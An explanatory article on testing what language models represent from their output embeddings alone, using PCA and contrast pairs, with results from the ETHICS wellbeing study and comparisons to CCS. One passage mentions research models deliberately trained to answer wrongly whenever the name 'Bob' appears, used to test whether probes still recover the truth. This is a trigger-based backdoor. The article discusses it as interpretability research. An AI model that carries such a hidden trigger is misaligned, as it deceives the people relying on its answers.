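# Testing what a model represents using only its output embeddings

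## What does it mean to test a model through its embeddings alone?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a language model returns for a whole piece of text. Companies sell embeddings mainly for search. Texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors, so a program can find a relevant document by comparing numbers instead of words. The same vectors also let outsiders study the model that produced them. In an embedding-only test, the tester sends texts to a model and uses only the embeddings it returns. If the vectors for pleasant situations differ in some regular way from the vectors for unpleasant ones, the tester can find that out without seeing inside the model.

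Embeddings are easy to collect but harder to interpret, because a score computed from them can match human judgments of pleasantness for several reasons, some of which have little to do with the model.

### From a text to a vector

In OpenAI's *Create embeddings* documentation, the sample request contains the text "Hello world", a model name and a setting that asks for three numbers. The sample reply contains 0.267, 0.535 and 0.802 (rounded). Real embeddings are much longer. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 returns 1,536 numbers, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* lists 3,072 as the default for Google's model, though the user can ask for fewer. The reply also includes a count of the text processed, for purposes such as billing, but no labels for the coordinates.

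When the model receives a request, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. The vector for "gums" can thus come to reflect that something hurt them. The vectors inside the network are called activations, and there is one for each token at each layer. A ten-token sentence in a 24-layer model has 240 activations, and an embedding service doesn't show any of them to its users.

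What the user sees is the result of pooling, the step that reduces many token vectors to one. Models differ here. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, compared seven embedding models that handle images as well as text. Some of the seven take the final-layer vector at the last token, others take it at a special token reserved for the purpose, and the two oldest designs use a pooled vector that a further layer has transformed. Li and colleagues then rescaled every vector to length one, which keeps its direction and discards its size. (OpenAI's three sample numbers also form a vector of length one.)

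Pooling activations into one vector can lose a lot of information. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions about an image from the image's embedding alone, and it scored between 28.25% and 33.21%, depending on the embedding model. A reference model that received the image itself scored 84.30%. The reference model's larger size may explain part of that gap, and compression may lose less information from text than from images. Still, failing to find a property in an embedding doesn't show that the property was missing from the activations.

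### How much of the model the tester sees

Writers on AI auditing usually sort access into three levels. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access lets a user design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers set during training) and the ability to train the model further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

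Output embeddings do not fit neatly into this scheme. Both lists of grey-box items include "input embeddings", but those are the token vectors that enter the first layer. The vector from an embedding service is an output that any customer can buy, so the definition strictly places it under black-box access. Yet it is very close to the network's final internal state, and it contains graded numerical information that is lost in a written answer. Output embeddings therefore make more sense as a separate level of access.

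| Access | What the tester receives | What the tester can do about pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | The words that the model writes | Ask which situation is more pleasant and grade the reply |
| Embeddings | One vector for each text | Look for a pattern in the vectors that follows pleasantness |
| Activations | A vector for each token at each layer | Look for the pattern layer by layer, before pooling |
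| Weights | The whole model | Remove or alter the pattern and see whether the model behaves differently |

### One pair of sentences, four terms

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) gives two short scenarios as an example. The first is "I bought a new toothbrush. The bristles felt soft." The second starts with the same sentence but continues "The bristles hurt my gums." People rank the first scenario as more pleasant.

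The property under test is pleasantness. A property here is any feature of a text for which the tester has an answer that does not come from the model. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, formally treats a property as a finite set of labels, with a true distribution over those labels for every input. For two toothbrush scenarios, the labels could be "the first is more pleasant" and "the second is more pleasant". The answers come from crowdworkers who were asked to take the view of a typical person from the US, so "true" means true according to that view.

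The two scenarios form a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ in the property and in as little else as possible. Subtracting one embedding from the other should cancel much of what the texts share (the toothbrush, the purchase, the first person) and leave mostly what separates them. The cancellation is never perfect. For instance, only one text mentions gums, and only one contains the word "hurt".

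A linear readout turns an embedding into a score by multiplying each coordinate by a weight and adding up the results. If *e*(*x*) is the embedding of text *x*, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant, then

score(*x*) = **w** · *e*(*x*) + *b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the soft toothbrush has the embedding (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) and the painful one has (0.6, −0.1, 0.3). With weights (0, 1, −0.5) and *b* = 0, their scores are 0.20 and −0.25, so the readout ranks the pair as people do. The first coordinate, which is the same for both texts, has weight 0 and doesn't affect the scores. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, and the score measures how far along that direction a text lies.

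One source of those weights is principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels for pleasantness or anything else. Given many embeddings, PCA shifts them so that their average is zero, then finds the direction along which they spread out most. That direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If the first component of a thousand everyday scenarios puts soft bristles at one end and sore gums at the other, pleasantness (or something correlated with it) accounts for much of how their embeddings differ. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, found that the first component from text-embedding-ada-002 ordered most such pairs correctly.

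### Three claims behind one verb

People would usually take such a result to show that the model "represents" pleasantness, but they use that word for at least three different claims.

The most modest claim is that pleasantness is recoverable from the vector, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, can use the embedding to guess better than chance which scenario people prefer. This requires only statistical dependence. In *Use and usability*, a review across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that in this sense a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Embeddings may meet this condition even more easily. Li and colleagues cite two systems that reconstruct text from sentence embeddings. Wherever reconstruction succeeds, anything a reader could work out from the text is also recoverable from the vector, including the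 number of vowels, but that doesn't show that the model has a concept of vowel count.

Even showing that information can be recovered from embeddings takes some care. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted human ratings of word meanings from the input vectors of BERT, an older language model. On one dataset, the predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.74. After the researchers shuffled the ratings, which should have destroyed any connection with meaning, the correlation was still 0.30. These vectors represented single words rather than whole texts, but in both settings it is a mistake to treat all of a prediction's success as evidence about the model.

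A stronger claim is that pleasantness lies along a simple direction, so that a linear readout can find it. Baker and colleagues explain the difference using the retina. Its signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but the brain must do much more processing before a weighted sum could pick the object out. Researchers value linear readability partly because the next stage of a network could easily compute a weighted sum, and partly because a linear readout can do little computation of its own. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that choosing "linear" is still an assumption about what counts as easy. If the direction is also the first principal component, the finding is stronger still, because the tester did not need labels to discover it.

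The strongest claim is that the model uses the information to perform its task, which is one of Harding's criteria for representing a property. The natural test is to remove the information from the activations and see whether performance suffers. A readout cannot show whether the model uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that when a classifier is trained on activations, the experimenter runs the model only to generate vectors, so the classifier's success doesn't show whether the property plays any part in the model's own predictions.

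An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer can use it. "Use" would have to mean either that earlier layers relied on pleasantness while computing the embedding, or that an outside program, such as a search engine, relies on it when comparing embeddings. A test of the embeddings alone can't show whether earlier layers relied on pleasantness. It could provide evidence about whether an outside program does, but that finding would be as much about the program as about the model.

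Philosophers disagree about how much of this the word "represents" should require. Harding notes that machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation, which makes the word nearly empty. She requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, so a state that represents pleasantness must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent a case. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to her first two and drops the third. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) classes embedding vectors as "statistical encodings" and argues that a state can share much information with something without representing it in the sense that matters for cognition. Baker and colleagues don't choose a single definition because they think different research projects need different concepts.

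The choice of word matters less than which claim the evidence supports. Freire, Tan and Emmons write that language models "develop implicit representations of human utility", which a reader could easily take to mean that the models use these representations. Their evidence concerns a direction in the embeddings that a simple readout can find. This is the most that an embedding-only test can show by itself, but it is a stronger result than showing that the information can be recovered.

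### What "no added training" covers

Embedding-only tests are attractively simple because the tester doesn't train the model to judge pleasantness. The model's weights stay exactly as the provider left them, though the provider may have trained it to make such judgments beforehand.

The tester may still fit parameters to the embeddings. PCA finds a line but doesn't identify which end is pleasant, since a direction and its opposite have the same spread. Freire and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer, to labelled pairs. With a single principal component, this sets only a sign and a threshold. In principle, the toothbrush pair alone could fix the sign, if the direction gets that pair right. With 300 components, the regression fits 300 weights to the labels, and a readout on the full ada-002 embedding fits 1,536. At that point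 the tester has trained a classifier, although "no added training" still describes the model accurately. Some methods, which Belinkov describes as probing without parameters, avoid this fitting, for example by grouping vectors into clusters or comparing distances between them.

Human knowledge of the property can also enter a test in ways other than labels. Freire, Tan and Emmons list four kinds of supervision, and call the choice of dataset one of the weakest and labels one of the strongest. The other two, prompt wording and pairing, seem to fit between them, with pairing the stronger, though their placement is debatable.

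The choice of dataset shapes what PCA can find. In a collection of everyday scenarios that people wrote to differ in pleasantness, pleasantness has a good chance of being the largest source of variation. If the collection also included recipes and court rulings, the first component would more likely separate the topics. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that their method benefits from a dataset built to isolate the concept.

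The tester can also name the property in the prompt, for example by sending "How pleasant is the following scenario?" followed by the toothbrush text, rather than the toothbrush text alone. The embedding may then reflect pleasantness more strongly than it otherwise would. This helps in testing whether the model can make the distinction, but makes it harder to tell whether the model does so unprompted.

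Running PCA on the differences between paired embeddings restricts the search to the ways two matched scenarios differ, so shared details such as toothbrushes mostly drop out. Whoever matched the scenarios had to know what pleasantness is, but the pairing does not reveal which member of each pair is the pleasant one.

Labels help reveal what the embeddings represent, and they contribute more when they are used to fit more weights. If they are used to fit only a sign and a threshold, the result depends almost entirely on the embeddings. A readout with 1,536 weights can usually reproduce any set of labels on a thousand training pairs, even labels assigned by coin toss, so its accuracy is meaningful only on pairs that were not used to train it.

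## How does the test work, step by step?

Freire and colleagues tested for pleasantness in a few steps. The same steps work for any property for which a tester can build pairs of texts.

1. The tester collects pairs that differ in the property, with a human answer for each pair, and splits them into a training set and a test set. Freire and colleagues used ETHICS Utilitarianism, a dataset of scenario pairs that people had ranked for pleasantness, with about 14,000 pairs for training and 5,000 for ordinary testing.
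2. The tester puts every text into the same prompt template.
3. The tester sends the results to the model and stores the embedding that comes back for each one.
4. The tester standardises each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, using averages and deviations from the training set only.
5. PCA on the standardised training vectors gives the first principal component, and with it a weight for every coordinate.
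6. The tester uses the training labels to fit a sign and a threshold.
7. The tester scores the test pairs with everything held fixed, and counts how many come out in the human order.

The template can be just the text itself. Freire and colleagues also tried four others. One puts "Consider the instantaneous pleasantness of" before the scenario, and another puts "is more pleasant than" after it. The second leaves the sentence unfinished, which suits a model that predicts the next word, because a sensible continuation depends on how pleasant the scenario was.

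Standardising matters because PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most. Without it, a coordinate that runs from −10 to 10 would dominate one that runs from −0.1 to 0.1, whatever either encodes. After standardising, every coordinate has a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), so a direction can stand out only if many coordinates rise and fall together along it. The drawback is that PCA would almost certainly miss pleasantness if a model encoded it in a single coordinate unrelated to the others, because that coordinate's variance of 1 would be no more than average.

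To fit the sign and threshold, the tester runs a logistic regression, which converts the score difference φ between two scenarios into a probability that the first is more pleasant:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*φ + *b*)).

The sign of *a* determines which end of the component is pleasant, and *b* sets the threshold. If a dataset lists the pleasant scenario first in every pair, the tester has to shuffle the order within each pair before this step. Otherwise, a large *b* gives a perfect score by making every answer "the first", regardless of the embeddings.

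Another option is to choose the sign using the test results. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which looks for a direction of truth in activations, tries both signs on each test set and reports the better accuracy. This slightly inflates the accuracy of a useless readout. On 400 test questions, the number in the paper's usual split, coin tosses would average about 52% under this rule instead of 50%. Fitting the sign on training pairs avoids the problem.

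### Single mode and paired mode

Freire and colleagues computed φ in two ways, which differ in where the subtraction comes:

single mode: φ = *P*(**s**) − *P*(**t**)

paired mode: φ = *P*(**s** − **t**)

Here **s** and **t** are the embeddings of the two scenarios, *S* and *T*, after the tester has put each into the template. *P* stands for standardising a vector and finding its position along the first component.

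With the same weights, both formulas give the same answer. The invented toothbrush embeddings from earlier, (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.1, 0.3), had scores of 0.20 and −0.25, which are 0.45 apart. Subtracting the embeddings first gives (0, 0.4, −0.1), and applying the weights (0, 1, −0.5) to that also gives 0.45. The modes give different results because they get their weights by running PCA on different data. With *N* training pairs, single mode runs PCA on 2*N* separate embeddings, while paired mode runs it on *N* differences.

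Some rough accounting shows what each mode isolates. Suppose that an embedding is the sum of three unrelated parts:

- *c*, which both members of a pair share (the toothbrush, the purchase);
- half of a vector **μ**, added for the pleasant member and subtracted for the unpleasant one;
- *e*, which covers everything peculiar to the one text.

Let σ_c² and σ_e² be the variances of *c* and *e* along the direction of **μ**. The total variance along that direction is then

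single mode: σ_c² + |**μ**|²/4 + σ_e²

paired mode: |**μ**|² + 2σ_e².

Pairing removes what the two texts in a pair have in common, quadruples the contribution of the property, and only doubles that of each text's peculiarities. A topic that varies a lot from pair to pair, such as dentistry or holidays, can rank first in single mode but mostly disappears in paired mode.

Single mode therefore finds the main way scenarios in general differ, and it gives a scale on which the tester can place one scenario by itself. If pleasantness comes first even in single mode, the result is more impressive, because more other differences could have come first.

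Freire and colleagues expected paired mode to do better, and on average it did, but by so little that they drew only a low-confidence conclusion. The margin may be small because paired mode discards variation that helps single mode find the right direction. What the two scenarios in a pair share can itself be pleasant or unpleasant, for example if both take place at a funeral.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Freire and colleagues also used templates that held both scenarios, such as "*S* is more pleasant than *T*". They subtracted the embedding of the reversed sentence from the embedding of the original. Both sentences contain the same words in a different order, so word content should cancel much better than it does between two separate scenarios. But one sentence is true and the other false, so the direction might track whether a comparison is true rather than how pleasant a situation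 is. The 2024 paper left these templates out.

### When the first component finds the property

The papers on pleasantness report accuracies without a theory of when PCA should succeed. A simple model of paired mode supplies one. Let the difference between the embeddings in a pair be

**d** = *y***μ** + **n**,

where **μ** is the difference that the property makes, *y* is +1 if the pleasant scenario comes first and −1 if it comes second, and **n** is everything else that separates the two texts. The tester has shuffled the pairs, so *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has nothing to do with **n**, which averages zero.

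PCA works from the covariance matrix of the differences, a table of how the coordinates vary together. Since *y*² is always 1 and the cross terms average out, this matrix is

Cov(**d**) = **μμ**ᵀ + Cov(**n**).

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalue of each one is the variance along it. Suppose for simplicity that one of the axes of the noise lies along **μ**, with variance σ². The property adds |**μ**|² to the variance along that axis and nothing to any other. So the first component points along **μ** only if

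|**μ**|² + σ² > every other eigenvalue.

Whether the component is any good at ranking pairs is a separate matter. Along **μ**, the score of a pair is *y*|**μ**| plus noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise follows a bell curve, the readout gets the pair right whenever the noise fails to push the score across zero, which happens with probability

accuracy = Φ(|**μ**|/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

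A property can meet either condition without meeting the other, because PCA ranks directions by total variance, and variance from noise counts as much as variance from the property. Suppose the largest competing eigenvalue is 1.5. A property with |**μ**|² = 1 and σ² = 0.04 would sort almost every pair correctly, but its total variance is only 1.04, so the first component misses it and performs at chance. A property with |**μ**|² = 0.01 and σ² = 2 has a total variance of 2.01, so it easily becomes the first component, but the resulting readout is right only about 53% of the time.

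Applying the same formula in reverse to the headline result for text-embedding-ada-002, 73.9% on the test pairs, gives |**μ**|/σ ≈ 0.64, because Φ(0.64) ≈ 0.739. If σ is 1, the property contributes 0.64² ≈ 0.41 to a total variance of 1.41, or about 29%. The other 71% of the variation between partners along this direction is unrelated to pleasantness. On this scale, any other direction with a variance above 1.41 would have replaced this one in paired mode.

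This result came from single mode, so the condition for first place does not apply directly, but the accuracy formula does, because for any fixed direction it depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. The 29% is therefore a share of the variance between partners along whatever component PCA found. For separate scenarios, pleasantness differences within pairs account for at most 17% of the variance, since by the earlier accounting |**μ**|²/4 is about 0.10 and σ_e² is 0.5. Most of the variance that put this component first must have come from other sources, possibly including pleasantness that both partners share.

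The model also assumes that every pair has the same gap in pleasantness. Real gaps vary, and noise reverses small ones more easily. If the gaps vary but are always in the same direction as the human ranking, 73.9% accuracy implies an average gap of at least 0.64σ, and the 29% becomes a minimum. The assumption that the noise has an axis exactly along **μ** is more problematic. Without such an axis, the first component tilts away from **μ** towards directions where the noise is large.

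Randomizing the order within each pair matters for PCA as well as for fitting the threshold. If the pleasant scenario always came first, *y* would always be +1, the average difference would be **μ**, and PCA, which first subtracts the average, would remove the property. If a fraction *p* of the pairs put the pleasant scenario first, the property contributes 4*p*(1 − *p*)|**μ**|² to the variance. At *p* = 0.9, that is 36% of its maximum contribution, which occurs at *p* = 0.5.

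### Why PCA is enough

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues, was the obvious alternative. It also looks for a direction without labels, but it trains the direction to behave as truth should. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers wrote one text that answers "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one that answers "No" (*x*⁻), and collected the activations for both. They subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". This removes the effect of the answer word, which is the same for every question, just as it removes pleasantness from unshuffled pairs. It keeps the effect of truth, because whether "Yes" is the true answer varies from question to question.

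CCS then fits a linear readout that turns each activation into a probability *p* of being true, and adjusts it to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

consistency = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

Probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second penalty, the readout could assign 0.5 to every answer and get a total penalty of 0 instead of 0.25.

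Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2%. Taking the first principal component of the "Yes" minus "No" differences, with no special penalties, averaged 69.2%. Emmons, who co-wrote the wellbeing study, argued from this small gap that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of the performance. Once the tester has subtracted matched texts, the wanted direction is usually prominent enough for any standard method to find. Part of the gap may come from the threshold, which CCS fits and the PCA version fixed at zero. Freire and colleagues cite Emmons's argument to explain why they chose PCA.

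There is some mathematics behind the similarity. The research group EleutherAI, in a write-up of a follow-up project, started from the identity

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*),

where *A* and *B* are the scores of the two texts in a pair. PCA on differences makes the left side as large as possible. It therefore favours directions on which both texts score far from the middle, which resembles confidence, and on which one scores high when the other scores low, which resembles consistency. PCA had the two ingredients of CCS all along.

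Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined the same similarity by testing parts of CCS separately. The confidence penalty is meant to stop CCS from answering 0.5 to everything. When they prevented this another way and removed the penalty, accuracy still fell sharply, for example from 99% to 67% on a dataset of claims about cities. When they kept only the confidence penalty, CCS found directions close to the first principal component. CCS therefore seems to work in large part because it favours directions with high variance, as PCA does by construction.

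Their results also show where Emmons's argument runs out. An average over datasets can hide complete failures. Schouten and Bloem tested activations from Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, at two positions: the answer itself and the full stop after it. At the answer, the first component did about as well as CCS on all the datasets where CCS was reliable. At the full stop, it fell to roughly chance on three of them:

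| Dataset | First component | Best later component | CCS (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about cities | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% |
| Number comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 92% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |

In all three cases, a direction separated the pairs, but something else had more variance. These are real-model examples of the accurate but low-variance property from the derivation. This is a bigger problem for embeddings, because someone with access to activations can read them at the answer instead of the full stop, while the user of an embedding service is limited to whatever position the provider pools from. An easy precaution is to test the first five or ten components separately and pick the one that works best on training pairs. The tester should then report that the labels were used to choose the component as well as its sign.

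Schouten and Bloem propose a replacement for CCS that doesn't share this weakness. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be tables of centred vectors, with one row per pair. PCA on differences solves the first of these equations for the direction **w** with the largest λ, and their method solves the second:

(X⁺ᵀX⁺ + X⁻ᵀX⁻ − X⁺ᵀX⁻ − X⁻ᵀX⁺) **w** = λ**w**

(−X⁺ᵀX⁻ − X⁻ᵀX⁺) **w** = λ**w**

The second equation drops the terms for how much each side varies on its own and keeps only those for how the two sides vary together. The method uses it to look for directions on which partners get opposite scores. With enough pairs, noise specific to one text drops out, whereas it counts double in paired PCA. Shared variation counts against a direction, so the method could miss a property that also varies a lot between pairs. It scored between 93% and 99% on the three datasets above. Unlike CCS, it has an exact solution and doesn't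 depend on a random starting point.

The eigenvalues can also show when the pairs differ in more than one property, which CCS can't do. If the pairs isolate one property, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two stood out, and the direction with the larger one tracked whether an answer described something good or bad, not whether it was correct. The calculation doesn't require activations, so a tester could apply it unchanged to output embeddings.

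The evidence for the shuffling argument is mixed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS and PCA readouts on model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, varying the share of correct solutions from none to all. The formula 4*p*(1 − *p*) predicts failure at both extremes. Both methods did much worse than on a balanced set when every solution was correct, but they did as well or better when every solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers. The simple model therefore leaves something out, but balanced pairs remain the safer choice, and shuffling has no downside.

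### Other ways to choose the weights

The alternatives to PCA differ mainly in how much they rely on labels.

| Readout | Where the weights come from | Labels needed to build it |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, or the eigenproblem above | Patterns of variation in the embeddings | A few, for sign and threshold |
| Difference of class means | Average pleasant embedding minus average unpleasant one | One for each training text or pair |
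| Logistic regression on the whole embedding | The weights that best predict the labels | One for each training pair |
| Two opposed phrases | Embedding of one phrase minus embedding of the other | None |
| Cosine ranking | Embedding of a single phrase | None |

All of them need labels on the test pairs, since accuracy means agreement with those labels.

The difference of class means estimates **μ** directly. With pairs, the tester puts the pleasant scenario first every time, subtracts, and averages. The noise shrinks as the number of pairs grows, so the property doesn't need to account for most of the variance, and the weak property that PCA missed is easy to find. In practice the gain over PCA can be small. EleutherAI compared the two methods on activations from models that researchers had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It trained the readouts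 on easy questions with truthful answers, then tested whether they could identify the truth on harder questions with "Bob" in the prompt. Averaged over layers, class means had an AUROC of 0.63 and PCA on differences had 0.611. AUROC is the chance that a true example scores above a false one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Logistic regression on every coordinate can do better still, but it can do so by using correlations in the dataset, which complicates the interpretation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pleasantness shifts the first coordinate of each difference by 1 and that the noise in that coordinate has standard deviation 1. A second coordinate contains only noise, also with standard deviation 1, and its correlation with the noise in the first is 0.8. The first coordinate alone gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of the noise and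 raises accuracy to 95%, even though the second coordinate holds no information about pleasantness by itself. The extra 11 points come from the correlation between the coordinates. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction along which a text would have to move to change class. The two coincide only when the property is unrelated to other features. Logistic regression estimates the separating direction, so the simpler estimate of **μ** is often the better choice for testing what the model represents.

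A tester can also define the direction in words, which requires no training examples at all. This is semantic projection. The tester embeds two opposed phrases, such as "a pleasant experience" and "an unpleasant experience", and uses the difference as the weights:

**w** = *e*("a pleasant experience") − *e*("an unpleasant experience").

Even the sign comes free, because the tester knows which phrase is which.

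The same idea is standard practice with CLIP, a model that gives images and texts vectors in one shared space. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes how the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" serves as a set of weights. A classifier multiplies each candidate phrase's weights by the embedding of an image and picks the phrase with the highest score. With two candidates, this is semantic projection with an image in place of the scenario, because the choice depends on whether the image has a positive score on the difference between the two phrases' embeddings.

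A direction defined in words tests something slightly different from PCA. It works only if the model places the *word* "pleasant" and pleasant *situations* on the same side of the space. Success is good evidence that the model does this, and it can't be the result of fitting because nothing was fitted. Failure is harder to interpret because the two phrases above also differ by a negative prefix, so the direction may partly reflect that prefix, which has little to do with situations like sore gums. Averaging over several differently worded pairs, such as "I enjoyed it" and "I hated it", should reduce the effect of such incidental differences.

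Cosine ranking is simpler again, and is roughly what a search engine does. The tester embeds one phrase and ranks scenarios by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and the phrase's:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**||**b**|).

If all the vectors have length one, the cosine is the weighted sum **a** · **b**, so ranking by cosine is a linear readout whose weights are the phrase's embedding. Those weights reflect everything about the phrase, including that it is short and abstract, so a short, abstract scenario may rank high for that reason alone, however miserable it is. Comparing only within matched pairs removes some of this effect, because partners tend to be similar in length and style. Subtracting the embedding of an opposite phrase removes more, so the extra embedding is usually worth computing.

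## What did the test of human wellbeing find?

Pedro Freire, ChengCheng Tan and Scott Emmons published the pleasantness test used as the example so far in a September 2023 blog post, then expanded it into a paper with Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks in 2024. Emmons says they ran the experiments for the post the winter before, when OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4. In the best-known result, text-embedding-ada-002 scored 73.9%, nearly matching the 74.6% of BERT-large, an older model trained on the full set of labelled training pairs.

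How much that near-tie means depends partly on the pairs.

### How people wrote and ranked the pairs

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and commonsense morality. The wellbeing part is called Utilitarianism, after the theory that people should bring about the highest possible wellbeing for everyone, but it covers only how pleasant a situation is for the person in it.

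Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the scenarios and ranked them from most to least pleasant. The scenarios in some sets open with the same sentence and differ only in what follows, as the toothbrush pair does. Seven other workers then re-ranked each neighbouring pair in a set, shown in random order. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a set if a majority agreed with its comparisons, so as few as four of the seven may have backed a given label. A readout that tracked typical opinion perfectly could still be marked wrong on some pairs with such a narrow majority.

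Many pairs are harder than the toothbrush one. In one, the narrator learns of a cancer diagnosis on a birthday, which people ranked as more pleasant than learning of it on a wedding day. In another, a mother insists on text messages during her child's first date, which people ranked above her insisting on coming along. Both scenarios in each of these pairs are unpleasant, and no single word shows which one people ranked higher.

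Hendrycks and colleagues asked for rankings because a coarse numerical scale would make it hard to separate scenarios that are about equally good. Rankings also suit PCA, since scores along a principal component have no natural unit or zero point, and only their order matters.

The dataset has 13,738 training pairs, 4,808 test pairs and a Hard Test set of 4,272 pairs, for which Freire and colleagues did not report results. With 4,808 test pairs, an accuracy near 74% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the 0.7-point gap between ada-002 and BERT-large could easily be due to chance.

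### Fourteen models, five templates

Freire and colleagues tested 14 models from four families:

| Family | Models | Numbers per embedding |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (Microsoft) | v3 extra small, small, base and large | 384 to 1,024 |
| Sentence Transformers | all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 384 to 768 |
| OpenAI GPT-3 | text-similarity-ada-001, -babbage-001 and -curie-001; text-embedding-ada-002 | 1,024 to 4,096 |
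| Cohere | small, medium and large | 1,024 to 4,096 |

The researchers describe every embedding as the final-layer vector at the first token. This makes sense for DeBERTa, where each token's vector can draw on the whole text. It can't be right for the OpenAI and Cohere models if they read from left to right, as the paper implies by classifying them as autoregressive. The first token's vector would then contain no information about later words, so every scenario beginning with "I" would get the same embedding. For those models, the researchers presumably used whatever vector the service returned.

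DeBERTa also differs from the other models because Microsoft built it for others to fine-tune, and nothing in its original training makes the first token's vector summarise a text. A poor score for DeBERTa may therefore result more from the researchers' choice to read that vector than from what the model represents.

The test put each scenario into five templates: the bare text, the three templates already mentioned, and one that added "is better than" after the scenario. On average, the choice of template made almost no difference. Mean accuracy across all models ranged from 68.8% to 69.6%, and the bare text scored 69.5%. Naming pleasantness in the prompt therefore did little to improve accuracy, which makes it more plausible that the models encode pleasantness unprompted. However, Freire and colleagues reported in the 2023 post that templates mattered a good deal for individual models,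 and that a template that helped one model could hurt another.

To train BERT-large, Hendrycks and colleagues fitted a score *U* for each scenario by minimising

−log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)),

where *s*₁ is the more pleasant scenario and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). Like the one-component readout, this is a logistic regression on a difference in scores, but here the labels adjusted the whole network, not just a sign and a threshold.

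### One component and three hundred

The 73.9% came from single mode with the bare text, the setting with the least help from the researchers. Freire and colleagues were surprised to get so close to a fine-tuned model, and the result is striking for a readout with almost nothing to fit.

BERT-large was a fairly easy benchmark, though. In the 2020 results, two other fine-tuned models did better on the same test set, RoBERTa-large with 79.5% and ALBERT-xxlarge with 81.9%, and even averaged word vectors reached 67.9% with the help of labels. Hendrycks and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to rate each scenario in turn, after showing it a few activities with made-up pleasantness ratings from 1 to 10, and got 73.7%. That was a different GPT-3 model from ada-002, so the comparison is loose, but the embedding test doesn't seem to have uncovered knowledge that couldn't be found by asking.

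Freire and colleagues credit the result to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. That conclusion is probably premature, because embedding models are usually trained further to place similar texts close together.

The highest accuracy in the experiment was 81.84%, using 300 components instead of one. Freire and colleagues claim that 10 to 50 components are "often enough" for state-of-the-art performance. This seems inconsistent with the 2020 results, because even the 300-component accuracy is slightly below ALBERT-xxlarge's. They also mention that other researchers got 88% on "the ETHICS dataset" by prompting GPT-4, but they don't specify which part of the dataset, so the figure may not be comparable.

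The averages for each family, taken over model sizes and templates, give a less flattering picture of the first component:

| Family | One component, single mode | One component, paired mode | 300 components, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 57.2% | 62.6% | 78% |
| GPT-3 | 62.9% | 63.2% | 80% |
| DeBERTa | 52.5% | 52.8% | 74% |
| Sentence Transformers | 55.0% | 56.8% | 73% |

The 73.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, comes from one of 140 combinations of model, template and mode, and is 11 points above the average for its own family. The claim that the first component of a language model's embeddings tracks pleasantness is therefore much better supported for ada-002 than for language models in general.

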